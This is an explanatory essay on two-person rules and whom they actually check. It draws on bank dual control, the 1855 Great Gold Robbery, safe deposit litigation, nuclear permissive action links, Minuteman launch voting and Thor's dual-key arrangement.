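# Two-person rules in nuclear weapons, banking and AI: checks on individual insiders and checks on whole organizations

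## What a two-person rule is and how to tell whom it checks

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to take part in an action, so that no one can do it alone. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to vaults and large payments, and software companies to changes in their systems. More recently, AI developers have applied it to the files that make up their trained models. The rule is usually aimed at insiders, people whose jobs give them legitimate access to what it protects.

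If a company requires two clerks to approve any large transfer, a clerk who wants to send the company's money to a friend's account needs a colleague's approval and will probably not get it. But the chief executive could order both clerks to approve the same transfer. If they comply, both approvals go into the log, the bank releases the payment, and everyone appears to have followed the rule. Either clerk could refuse, but the chief executive can dismiss a clerk who refuses, assign someone more willing, or announce that the rule does not apply to this transfer.

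An organization's leaders can appoint, instruct and dismiss the approvers, and they can change the rule itself. Auditors use the term "management override" when senior managers set aside controls that bind everyone else, or order staff to do so. A two-person rule that works well against a clerk can be nearly worthless against the clerk's employer, and readers cannot tell whether it is from a description of the procedure alone.

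### Forms of the rule

Most people picture a two-person rule as joint presence, with two people in one place, each watching the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance of material by at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction to units that handle nuclear weapons, applies this through "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they touch it.

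Split keys rely on a physical barrier instead of one person watching another. Two people hold different keys, or different halves of a combination, so neither can open the lock alone. Banks call this dual control, and software can split a digital key in much the same way.

In sequential approval, one person proposes an action and the other approves it later, often from a screen, so the two need never meet. The computing version is multi-party authorization, in which a system blocks access or a change until a second person approves. With two people, it is also called "two-party control" or "two-party authorization". Its weakness is that the approver may see only the information in the request.

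Segregation of duties divides a transaction among several people, so that whoever starts it does not also approve or record it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets control standards for federal agencies. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which took effect with fiscal year 2026, tells managers to consider separating authority over an operation, custody of the assets and the accounting. If an employee pays a fictitious supplier, the colleague who keeps the accounts then has a chance to notice. NIST's catalogue of security controls applies the same principle to computing. Staff who grant access to a system should not also audit that access, according to the text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*.

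Any of these forms can be enforced by equipment or by people following procedures. Robert Pedersen of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, makes this distinction in *Two-Person Control* (2017), where he separates engineered implementation, such as locks and software, from human implementation, which depends on people keeping to the procedures. A manager can waive a procedure just by saying so. A safe with two combinations is harder to bypass, because the manager has to get the missing combination from whoever knows it or have the authority to order a new lock.

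### Mistakes and wrongdoing

The Air Force instruction is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing either an "incorrect act" or an "unauthorized procedure." A second person can be good at preventing one and useless at preventing the other.

To catch a mistake, the second person has to understand the task and pay attention, so the Air Force requires each team member to know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect an error promptly. Nobody has a motive to resist the correction, since even a chief executive wants a clerk to spot a mistyped account number.

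Stopping deliberate wrongdoing takes the same understanding, plus a willingness to refuse someone who wants the request approved. A clerk who catches a mistyped number may still knowingly approve an improper transfer because refusing would get the clerk fired. A good record of catching errors is therefore weak evidence that a rule can restrain the people at the top. Willingness to refuse is also not enough by itself, because an incorruptible approver who does not understand the request will approve a well-disguised theft.

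### How many can act and how many can block

Many organizations use more than two approvers. Under a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n key-holders can act, so k colluders can do whatever the rule is meant to prevent. Blocking an action takes n − k + 1 refusers, because that leaves only k − 1 people who could approve it. If n stays the same, raising k by one therefore lowers the number of refusers needed by one.

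| Rule | Fewest who can act | Fewest who can block | Refusals an order can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 of 10 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A 2-of-10 rule stops a lone insider as surely as a 2-of-2 rule, but it is a weak check on an order from above, because the action can go ahead even if eight of the ten people refuse.

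A high threshold can make a system inconvenient or even unusable. The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a way to split a digital key among n people. His paper *How to Share a Secret* (1979) considers a company that signs its cheques electronically. Giving every executive the whole signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require any three signatures, so that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Shamir also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. Under an n-of-n rule, one death or lost key has the same effect as a veto and locks everyone out. A 3-of-5 rule survives the loss of any two shares, and a thief who steals two learns nothing useful.

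Shamir's paper ends with a variation in which a company gives each executive one share of the key, each vice-president two and the president three. Signing a cheque still requires three shares, so any three executives can sign together, a vice-president can sign with one other executive, and the president can sign alone. To tell whether a three-share requirement checks the president, one therefore also needs to know how many shares each person holds.

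### Independence, persuasion and replacement

Counting approvers shows how many people must go along with an abuse, but not how likely they are to do so. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a compliance guideline for state agencies, states the usual premise that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one person. How much less likely depends on how independent the people are of each other. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

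Suppose that 1% of staff are dishonest. A control that relies on one person fails 1 time in 100. If a company pairs its staff at random, and each partner's honesty is independent of the other's, both partners are dishonest in 1 in 10,000 pairs (0.01 × 0.01).

But a thief need not wait for chance to supply a dishonest partner. Colleagues can be friends, and friends can persuade, bribe or deceive each other. If a dishonest person can win over the partner 1 time in 10, the pair fails 0.01 × 0.1 of the time, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times worse than the independent figure and still ten times better than one person alone. (It counts only schemes that one particular member of the pair starts. If either may start one, the rate roughly doubles.)

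Much practical advice aims to make the partner harder to win over. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue that US federal agencies work from, suggests rotating dual-authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion, the secret cooperation of people who are supposed to check each other (the entry is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*). Rotation gives two clerks less time to build the trust that a conspiracy needs, but it doesn't protect against the person who draws up the rota.

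Two people can also stop being independent when a single cause acts on both at once. Pedersen describes two robberies in which splitting access made little difference because both people faced the same threat. In 1983 a gang entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee had told the gang which guards to look for. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards and got both parts. In Belfast in 2004, robbers seized the families of two Northern Bank officials who held keys to the vault. The officials worked through the day and let the gang in after closing time, and the gang stole £26.5 million.

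An order from the chief executive is a milder cause that works in the same way. GAO accepts that segregation of duties can reduce the risk of management override but cannot absolutely prevent it, because people can collude. The two clerks in the opening example are arguably a harder case, because each can obey the order openly without colluding with the other or even speaking to them.

Suppose each candidate for a clerk's job has a 20% chance of agreeing to an improper order, independently of the others. A leader who cannot replace the two clerks gets both approvals 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A leader who already has one approval and can try ten people for the other seat fails only if all ten refuse. The chance of that is about 11% (0.8¹⁰), so the leader succeeds 89% of the time. A leader who has to fill both seats from the same ten people succeeds 62% of the time. Under a 2-of-10 rule,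 the leader has the same 62% chance without dismissing anyone, because the leader can ask all ten. Under a 6-of-10 rule, the chance drops to about 0.6%, as long as the ten keep their posts.

In practice, candidates don't all have the same, independent chance of agreeing. A leader will ask the most pliable first, and people who have seen a colleague lose a job for refusing may become easier to persuade, or angrier. Replacing people also takes time and creates witnesses. If each candidate has a 20% chance of agreeing, a leader will meet four refusals on average before the first acceptance. Those four witnesses matter only if someone outside the leader's control will listen to them.

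### Three questions to ask of any two-person rule

The calculation turns on facts about power that descriptions of a procedure often leave out. Three questions bring them to light:

1. Who appoints the second person?
2. Who can replace them?
3. Who can change or suspend the rule?

Appointment matters because a leader who picks the approver can choose someone likely to comply. The 20% in the illustration may then be 90% before anyone gives an improper order, and the leader doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

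The classic statement on replacement comes from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt removed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), having written that "your mind and my mind" did not go along together on its policies. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the removal, reasoning that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Less blunt methods than dismissal, such as moving an approver to other work or giving the request to a different approver, have the same effect on the odds of approval.

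The power to change or suspend a rule can make the other two answers irrelevant. The Air Force instruction permits departures from the two-person rule when a weapon system's safety rules authorize them, or when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. Both exceptions are reasonable, and the instruction excludes war exercises from the definition of an emergency. But the instruction is an order of the Secretary of the Air Force, and team members report deviations to a supervisor. It is a serious check on technicians, but it was not designed to check the Secretary.

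An outside approver is a person or body whose consent is required and whom the organization cannot appoint, instruct or dismiss. This is a better check on the leadership than an approver it can choose or replace, but it still fails if the leadership can repeal the requirement for consent. The outside approver must also be trusted. Pedersen notes that someone must vet the people who carry out two-person control, someone else must vet the vetter, and so on with no natural end.

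### Why an organization may want its leaders exempt

None of this shows that a leader should need a second signature. Alexander Hamilton made much of the case against requiring one in *The Federalist 70* (1788), where he argued that a US president should share executive power with nobody. He held that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any group, and that a council with a veto would make the executive habitually feeble and slow, which would be most dangerous in war. NIST shares some of this concern in its entry on dual authorization, where it tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring it when public safety depends on an immediate response. This seems a better argument for exempting urgent actions than for exempting leaders, since most payments can wait an hour, whoever requests them.

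Hamilton gave more weight to accountability. When several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and after some scandalous appointments the governor blamed the council while its members blamed his nominations. Hamilton thought a small council was worse than none. Unless there are too many members to combine easily, an artful leader can win them over, and they become his accomplices and "a cloak to his faults". This is similar to the point about low thresholds. Hamilton concluded that the executive should have no council, but his argument about small councils could also support a larger one, or one whose members the leader does not choose.

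The accountability argument also depends on someone being able to hold the leader to account. Hamilton assumed an executive who depended on the people and whom they could remove or punish for misconduct. Removal and punishment come after the act, so they do little good when the act is irreversible or when the leader controls the votes needed for removal.

The remaining argument, based on the chain of command, prevailed at the Supreme Court in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and it overruled whatever was left of the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the voters. If anything, the ruling relies on the earlier Court's remark about independence, since the majority wanted officials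 to be removable so that they would stay answerable to the president. The limits of the principle are not settled. On the same day, the Court ruled narrowly against the administration over a Federal Reserve official who had no chance to argue her case before her dismissal, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

The majority also raised a practical objection to independence. It argued that officials whom the president cannot control are still not free of control, and often become more subservient to Congress. A company that accepts an outside approver faces a similar difficulty, because it has to settle who chooses the approver and what happens if the approver refuses everything.

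## Shared keys in vaults and safe deposit boxes, 1855 to 1914

The two-person rule predates the Cold War by roughly a century. By 1855 a British railway was carrying gold in safes with two locks, and Pedersen found no account that treats those safes as unusual even then. People often trace the rule to the Cold War and the pair of officers who turn separate keys to launch a missile. Pedersen quotes a security researcher who dates the idea to that period, and a military paper that derives it from chemical and nuclear weapons programmes.

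### The Great Gold Robbery

The South Eastern Railway carried bullion from London to Folkestone, in Kent, and its steamers took the gold on to Boulogne for delivery to Paris. On the night of 15 May 1855, thieves took about £12,000 worth from safes on the mail train and left lead shot in its place. In *The Bullion Robbery on the South–Eastern Railway*, Willmore (2025) transcribes the trial reports that *The Times* printed in January 1857. The main witness was Edward Agar, a professional thief who had carried out the robbery and was serving a life sentence for another crime. The prosecutor warned the jury not to believe Agar without confirmation, and called railway staff and the locksmith to confirm his account.

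Each safe had two Chubb locks. According to Pedersen, the railway kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. The trial evidence fits this poorly. The prosecutor said that trusted employees held keys in London, in Folkestone and on the boats. According to the British Transport Police, the captain's keys opened the safes at Boulogne, so he must have held every key needed. At Folkestone, Agar watched a clerk lock a safe with a key that shared a label with a second key, then put both in the cash till. Agar suspected that the second key was for the other lock. If so, anyone with access to the till could open the safe alone.

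William Pierce, a ticket printer whom the railway had dismissed in 1850, came up with the idea for the robbery. Agar thought it impossible without impressions of the keys. Two railway employees joined them: James Burgess, a guard with 13 years' service, and William Tester, a clerk in the traffic superintendent's office.

Their chance came in 1854, when a key went missing on one of the boats and the railway asked Chubb to alter the locks. The superintendent signed the letters ordering the work, but Tester wrote them. When the new keys reached the office, Tester took them to a beer shop near London Bridge station. Agar asked for a bedroom, pretending he needed to wash his hands, and pressed one of the keys into wax there.

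The thieves copied the second key without bribing anyone at Folkestone. Tester had introduced Agar to a clerk there, but the clerk told him little. Agar then had Pierce send a box of gold coins by rail to a "Mr Archer", collected it from the Folkestone office under that name, and saw which cupboard the safe key came from. Soon afterwards the two men waited until the staff went out to meet a boat. Pierce walked in and took the key, Agar made an impression of it at the door, and Pierce put it back. One key-holder, a Mr Ledger, told the court that he usually kept his key in his pocket but sometimes in a cupboard or desk, and that he had known the office to be empty perhaps a dozen times.

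Agar filed copies of the keys from the impressions and made seven or eight trips in the guard's van to try them, while Burgess looked on. Guards usually changed trains every month, which should have limited the time Burgess had. But Tester kept the rota, and he added "and May" to the entry that put Burgess on the mail train for April. The deputy superintendent saw the change, heard that such extensions were not unusual, and allowed it.

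On the night of the robbery, Burgess stepped out of the station and wiped his face to signal that the train was carrying gold. Agar slipped into the van and hid under Burgess's apron until the train left. He then unlocked the safes, forced open the boxes inside, swapped the gold for shot and resealed the boxes with wax. Burgess was the only guard with the gold. The train's second guard, John Kennedy, did not usually visit Burgess's van and did not see him between London and Dover.

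The gang did not pick any locks or threaten key-holders as robbers did in 1983 and 2004. They may not have needed both keys. When Mr Chubb, the locksmith, inspected the safes after the robbery, he found every No. 2 lock so corroded that its key would not open it, apparently "for want of use". He thought the locks had been like that for some time. If he was right, the staff had been relying on one lock. The railway had bought good equipment for a two-person rule, but its staff also left the keys within one person's reach.

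Weighing the gold worked better, at least for detecting the theft. The boxes had been weighed in London, and at Boulogne one of them was 40 pounds lighter. The weights in Paris matched those at Boulogne, so the theft must have happened before the gold reached France. The weights didn't identify the thieves, and the four men kept their secret for more than a year. It came out because Pierce kept money that Agar, by then in prison, had left for Fanny Kay, the mother of his child. Kay went to the authorities, and Agar confirmed her story.

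### Why liability favoured a second person

Mr Abell, one of the bullion merchants, testified that the railway resisted his claim for the lost gold until December 1855, arguing that the robbery had happened in France. Anyone who guards other people's property has to prepare for such disputes as well as for theft. Pedersen argues that American safe deposit companies adopted two-person rules more because of liability than for the sake of protection itself.

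Safe deposit companies rented out small locked boxes inside a guarded vault. The first in the United States opened in New York in 1865 and advertised that renters would have "complete control" of their boxes. That privacy made disputes over losses hard to settle, because the company did not know what a renter had put in the box and the renter did not know who had been in the vault.

In January 1878, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania delivered an opinion on a loss of this sort in *Safe Deposit Co. v. Pollock*. Pollock kept government bonds in a box he rented in Pittsburgh, and he alone had the keys. From time to time he took the bonds out to cut off the interest coupons, and on one visit he found four missing, worth $3,000 in all. There was no sign that anyone had broken into the vault or tampered with the lock. The jury found that Pollock had put the bonds in the box and had not removed them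 himself.

The company had promised to keep a constant watch over the safe, keep other renters out of it, and protect the contents from dishonest employees, though it had not guaranteed the contents. The court reasoned that someone must have entered the vault and opened the box with a key that fitted. That was enough to suggest carelessness by the company, whether the thief was an employee, another renter or a stranger, so the company had to explain the theft. It could not satisfy the jury, and the court upheld the verdict against it.

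In Pittsburgh, anyone coming from the office outside business hours needed two keys to reach the bonds. During business hours the vault was open and one key was enough. The judgment did not require companies to use two keys at all times, but it gave them a reason to, since a company whose staff cannot open a box alone has a much better explanation to offer a jury.

In September 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association reported on the law of safe deposit companies at a meeting in New York. Pedersen, who quotes the report at length, calls it the oldest foundational document he found on preventing unauthorized access under two-person control. The committee thought that a renter should first have to prove the loss, and that the company should then escape liability if it showed that it had not been negligent, without having to explain where the property went. The committee also reported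 that attendants often took out and replaced boxes while "handling both keys", sometimes with the renter out of sight. It attributed this to excessive courtesy by the staff or laziness by the customers.

Its advice included these rules:

- Two people should be present whenever the vault is opened or closed.
- Where the vault has a time lock, a clockwork device that keeps the door shut until a set hour, a second person should check the hour.
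- An attendant should always be present while the vault is open.
- The company should never keep a key to a box after renting it out.
- The renter should be present when the box goes back in its place.

The first two rules put a second employee beside the first. An employee who sets a time lock alone could arrange for the door to open in the middle of the night, and a colleague who checks the hour makes that harder. The colleague is also a potential witness. The committee imagined a company defending itself by calling every employee with access to the vault to swear that nobody but the renter had opened the box. A jury would have to decide how much weight to give their testimony, because all the witnesses worked for the defendant.

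### The customer's key

Two employees at a vault door check each other but not their employer, which can give them both the same order. The last two rules on the committee's list involve someone the company does not employ. If a box opens only with both the customer's key and the company's key, no employee can open it alone, and all the employees together cannot open it either, even on the company president's orders.

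In the terms used earlier, the customer is an outside approver. The company can refuse to renew the lease, but it cannot give the customer's key to someone more willing to open the box. The customer is unusually well suited to this role because a renter knows what is in the box, wants it to stay there, and loses nothing by refusing. The check protects only property whose owner holds a key, so a company could respect every customer's key and still defraud its shareholders.

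The check is also easy to lose. If the company keeps a duplicate of the customer's key, its staff can open the box without the customer. If the customer hands over the key and leaves, the attendant has both keys and can open the box alone. The second lock therefore does little to restrain the company unless it keeps no duplicate and the attendant puts the box back in front of the customer.

The company's key protects the customer against other people. Towle (2012), then an officer of a company that insured banks, criticized boxes that need only one key, in vaults where a machine checks the size of the visitor's hand. A renter who has stolen another renter's key can enter to visit his own box and then open the other one. Towle warned that such systems often cannot be insured, so liability was still a reason to use a second key a century later. Some renters also required two people to be present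 to open a box. In that case, according to Jefferson's *Banking Practice And Foreign Exchange*, an old banking manual, the company recorded a description of each person on the same identification card.

### When the state wanted a say

The clearest early description of the two-key box comes from a company that was trying to escape a 1909 Illinois inheritance tax law. The law required a safe deposit company to give the state's Attorney General and Treasurer ten days' notice before releasing a dead renter's property, and the officials could examine the contents at delivery. The company also had to hold back enough to pay the tax, unless the officials agreed in writing to the release of everything. A company that disobeyed was liable for the tax and a $1,000 penalty.

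The National Safe Deposit Company, which had 13,291 boxes, sued, arguing that it could not be responsible for property it did not control. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *National Safe Deposit Company v. Stead* (1914), the company explained that each box needed two keys or two combinations, one held by the renter and the other by the company's agents. Access therefore required "the joint act of the customer and the Company", and the company had "no right or means of access to the box itself".

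The company had an obvious interest in appearing unable to open the boxes. But its own lawyers told the Court that it assumed a right of forcible entry in exceptional cases, and its contract provided for changing the lock if a renter lost the key. The company could therefore get into a box, but without the customer's key it could not do so in the ordinary way, with two proper approvals and no sign that anything was wrong.

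The Court ruled for Illinois. It declined to settle who possessed the contents during the renter's life, but noted that the renter could not reach them alone either, because the company controlled the vault and held the master key. The company was already liable if it let the wrong people take a customer's property, so the state could also set the timing and conditions for releasing a dead customer's property.

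The renters arguably had the better complaint. Of the 9,702 boxes in use, 4,104 had joint renters. The law sealed those too when one renter died, so the survivor lost access to his or her own property for at least ten days. The Court rejected this complaint, saying that people who rent a box together do so knowing that the state may legislate to protect the estate of whichever dies first. The renters had also renewed their one-year leases since the law passed.

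Illinois gained a good deal of power over these boxes without holding a key. Each box needed two keys to open, so the state could keep it shut by threatening the company with a penalty if it used its key. The same threat could not open a box, because the company's key did not work alone. Under the statute, officials inspected the contents when someone came to collect them. Two governments that each hold a key to the same weapon have similar power, since either can prevent its use but neither can use it alone. But Illinois had also written the rule, and neither the renter nor the company could stop the legislature from adding a third party to the arrangement. The customer's key protected the renter from the company for as long as the contract and the courts upheld it.

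## Nuclear weapons: guarding against the lone officer, from 1946

After the Second World War, the United States first divided control of its atomic bombs between two organizations rather than two people. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took charge of the bombs, while the armed forces kept the aircraft that would drop them. A general who wanted to use a bomb without permission would have had to get the bomb from civilians outside the military chain of command. The AEC was an outside approver for the generals, who could neither appoint its members nor give them orders, but not for the president, who nominated the commissioners and could direct them to hand over weapons.

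This division was easier to maintain with early bombs because their nuclear cores were removable, so the AEC could keep the cores while the military held the rest. But the arrangement was slow, and during the 1950s presidents moved more and more complete weapons to military bases, many of them overseas. Designers also replaced the removable cores with sealed ones. By the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile, and an officer with access to a weapon no longer needed a civilian to supply the core.

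Researchers were studying the danger by October 1958. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online archive, gives that date for a study of accidental and unauthorized detonation by Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force. Around then, engineers fitted some weapons with mechanical locks that had two combinations. Two people each learned one combination, as in a bank's dual control. The arrangement could stop one disturbed or disloyal officer, but not a commander who ordered both people to open the lock, or soldiers who forced them to.

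### Locks that need a code from above

Officials in Washington worried most about the weapons assigned to NATO allies. American guards, called custodians, formally had charge of these weapons, but allied troops greatly outnumbered them, and some officials feared that the allies could simply take the weapons. President John F. Kennedy wondered whether American control "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for new locks were under way. A task force had found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

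The new lock was the permissive action link, or PAL, which stops a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. It committed the government to buy PALs for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had offered five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which included weapons for American forces, at an estimated cost of about $23 million. The AEC expected to finish the work in August 1964.

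Wiesner listed four aims that a permissive link might serve, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

1. Guarding weapons against "an individual psychotic".
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat.
4. Making sure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use weapons it had seized by force.

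An ordinary two-person rule does little beyond stopping psychotic individuals. Wiesner thought that existing measures already gave some protection against them, and that the new locks would probably make that protection decisive. He was more cautious about whole units, writing that the locks would "deter" unauthorized use. He did not expect the locks to stop captors who had time to work on a stolen weapon, because that would require a mechanism to destroy the weapon when someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal and political requirements to others.

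Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so as a stopgap they would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Custodians would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile so small that troops might carry it close to the front.

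A PAL restrains only people who don't have the number that unlocks it, and Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold that number. If a distant headquarters holds it, a whole battalion can agree to fire a weapon and still be unable to. The battalion's officers cannot get past the lock by recruiting more accomplices, whereas two bank clerks can defeat dual control by colluding. If the American custodian at the base holds the number, the lock restrains the allied troops nearby but not the custodian.

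Wiesner offered the second arrangement to reassure commanders who might worry that a communications failure would leave them with useless weapons. The government could release the numbers to the custodians "if circumstances demand" and return to the old state of readiness. But those circumstances would presumably be high tension or combat, when he wanted the locks to prevent unauthorized use.

Permissive action links (PALs) let the people at the top of the chain of command check entire units and allied armies, but they don't give anyone below a way to check the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, as Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons*. Presidents therefore had good reason to favour PALs. By March 1963 the programme had the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

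### Splitting the code

A code moves the problem to the people who make, carry and store it. The armed forces deal with this through split knowledge, meaning no one person knows enough to use the code.

The clearest public example comes from the aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles, the US land-based nuclear missiles, if an attack destroys the launch centres on the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022) covers secret data stored in two halves, each in its own memory unit. Once the crew has loaded the data, two locks secure the equipment, and no one may know both combinations or control both keys. If the data is not loaded, the aircraft may carry only one half. No one who knows any part of the current unlock codes may board without an escort, and people who look after certain code documents cannot serve as launch crew until the codes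 expire.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) bars whole courier teams and installation teams, as well as individuals, from having at one time a combination of codes and devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. Two couriers working together would therefore still not have enough between them.

### Two people in the room

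Codes protect against an unauthorized launch, but a technician with a screwdriver can do harm without launching anything. The U.S. Air Force therefore relies on no-lone zones, where people who work on or near weapons must be accompanied. Its current instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), replaced the 2013 text described earlier. The 2013 text said the two-person concept was there "to make sure" that a lone individual could not perform an incorrect or unauthorized act. The 2020 instruction says the concept should "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which is more modest and probably more accurate.

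As before, each member of a two-person team must know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Each must also be trained, assigned to the job, and certified under a programme that screens people for reliability. A member who sees the other do something wrong must act at once to stop it and then report it. Anyone in the armed forces who ignores these duties commits a military offence.

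Some rules specify who counts as a second person. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance cannot be the partner of someone inside. The Air Force lets a team member use a lavatory inside the zone if at least two other members remain, the lavatory gives no access to the weapon, and the others know where the person is.

Locks can sometimes replace the second person. When maintenance staff have removed all the critical components from a launch centre, one qualified guard may watch the door alone if two padlocks secure it and different people know the combinations. In 2022 the U.S. Air Force amended the instruction (U.S. Air Force, 2020) to require that if the guard knows neither combination, no member of the maintenance team may know both at any point.

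Local commanders authorize the members of these teams, including the second person. Changing the rule is harder, because the missile rules come from the Secretary of Defense, and the Air Force may make them stricter but may not loosen them by itself. The rules apply even in war. In an emergency a commander may depart from many of them, but no one may fire a weapon without an authenticated order.

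Minuteman launch crews work long underground shifts in pairs, and one officer may sleep. Both must be awake if the sealed container holding their authentication codes is open, if an outsider is present (with an exception for certain senior officers), or if the blast door is not secured. For much of a shift, then, only one officer is awake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two cases, at Minot in April 2013 and at Malmstrom that May, in which officers deliberately left the door open while one of them slept. The Air Force punished both members of each crew. Neither case involved attempted sabotage, but they illustrate how easily two tired colleagues can agree to ignore a rule that each is supposed to enforce on the other.

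### The Minuteman vote

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres miles apart, each with a crew of two officers. When a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it by checking its codes against those in their sealed container. The order also contains the code that unlocks the missiles. The officers then turn their launch switches together. Designers have long put such controls out of one person's reach. In the older Titan II silos, for example, the two switches were too far apart for anyone to work both, as Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule*.

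Even then, one crew has cast only one vote, and an immediate launch takes votes from two of the squadron's five crews. The system is therefore a 2-of-2 rule inside each centre and a 2-of-5 rule among the centres. Whether refusals prevent an immediate launch depends on how the refusing officers are spread across the centres.

| Who refuses the order | Officers refusing | Crews still voting | Result |
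|---|---|---|---|
| One officer in each of three crews | 3 | 2 | Missiles launch |
| Both officers in three crews | 6 | 2 | Missiles launch |
| One officer in each of four crews | 4 | 1 | No immediate launch |

Six of the ten officers can refuse and all 50 missiles can still launch. Four officers can prevent an immediate launch only if each belongs to a different crew.

Suppose, for illustration, that each officer independently has a 30% chance of refusing. A single crew would then cast its vote 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), but at least two of the five crews, enough to launch the missiles, would do so about 80% of the time. If the chance of refusal is 10%, the missiles launch more than 99% of the time. The arrangement lets a squadron launch after an attack has destroyed three of its centres, so it also lets the squadron launch if three crews refuse. In reality refusals would not be independent,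 since all five crews would receive the same order at the same moment after the same training.

Other crews can also cancel a vote. According to the U.S. Air Force, at least two centres must normally be able to monitor each missile and send it a command that inhibits launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must begin to inhibit it immediately. To give crews time, the timer for a single vote must run for at least 30 minutes.

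The timer would serve little purpose unless a lone vote took effect when the time ran out, presumably so that the last surviving centre could still launch. Two rogue officers in one centre would therefore need a valid unlock code, and every other crew would have to be dead, cut off or inattentive for half an hour. That is a strong check on a lone crew, but it also means that four crews refusing a real order could not stop a launch by doing nothing. At least one would have to cancel the fifth crew's vote before the timer expired, and the rules provide for cancelling only unauthorized commands. The published rules set no waiting period for two votes, so if two crews acted together, three dissenting crews would have little or no time to intervene.

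If only one centre can monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew must normally erase the launch codes and keep only the inhibit code, so that the centre can stop a launch but not start one. At high readiness the Air Force may restore the launch codes, but then two full crews serve in that centre and all four officers must authenticate the order.

### Submarines

No other crew can outvote a missile submarine's crew or cancel its commands. Pairs of officers authenticate the launch order, and the captain and executive officer must agree that it is genuine. The captain then needs a key, and the weapons officer separately operates the trigger that fires the missiles. Many other sailors have to bring the boat to the right depth and prepare the missiles.

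This rule is stricter than the Minuteman vote in one respect, because the submarine launches no missiles if the captain refuses, whereas one officer's refusal in a missile squadron removes only one vote of five. It is weaker against a captain who wants to launch without authority, because everyone whose cooperation the captain needs is a subordinate on the same boat. The captain can give them all the same false account of the order and can try to replace an officer who objects.

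Until the late 1990s, American submarines relied on people and procedures to prevent an unauthorized launch, and a united crew could physically have launched without anything from shore. The Navy then put the captain's key in a safe whose combination arrives with the launch order. Even if the whole crew conspired, they would now have to break into the safe to get the key without that order. As with a permissive action link (PAL) on a bomb in Europe, the check on the commander comes from higher up the chain of command.

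### Two governments, one key each

Around 1960, the second key-holder for some missiles in allied countries answered to another government. The best-documented case is Thor, a missile with a range of 1,500 miles. The United States placed 60 of them in Britain under an agreement signed in February 1958. Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated them, but the 1946 Act required the warheads to stay under American control, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

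*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two officers received their orders through separate chains of command, one from the Air Ministry in London and the other from the US Strategic Air Command. Neither government could dismiss the other's key-holder or order him to turn his key. Like the two keys to a safe deposit box, the arrangement was a check on the leaders of both sides as well as on their staff.

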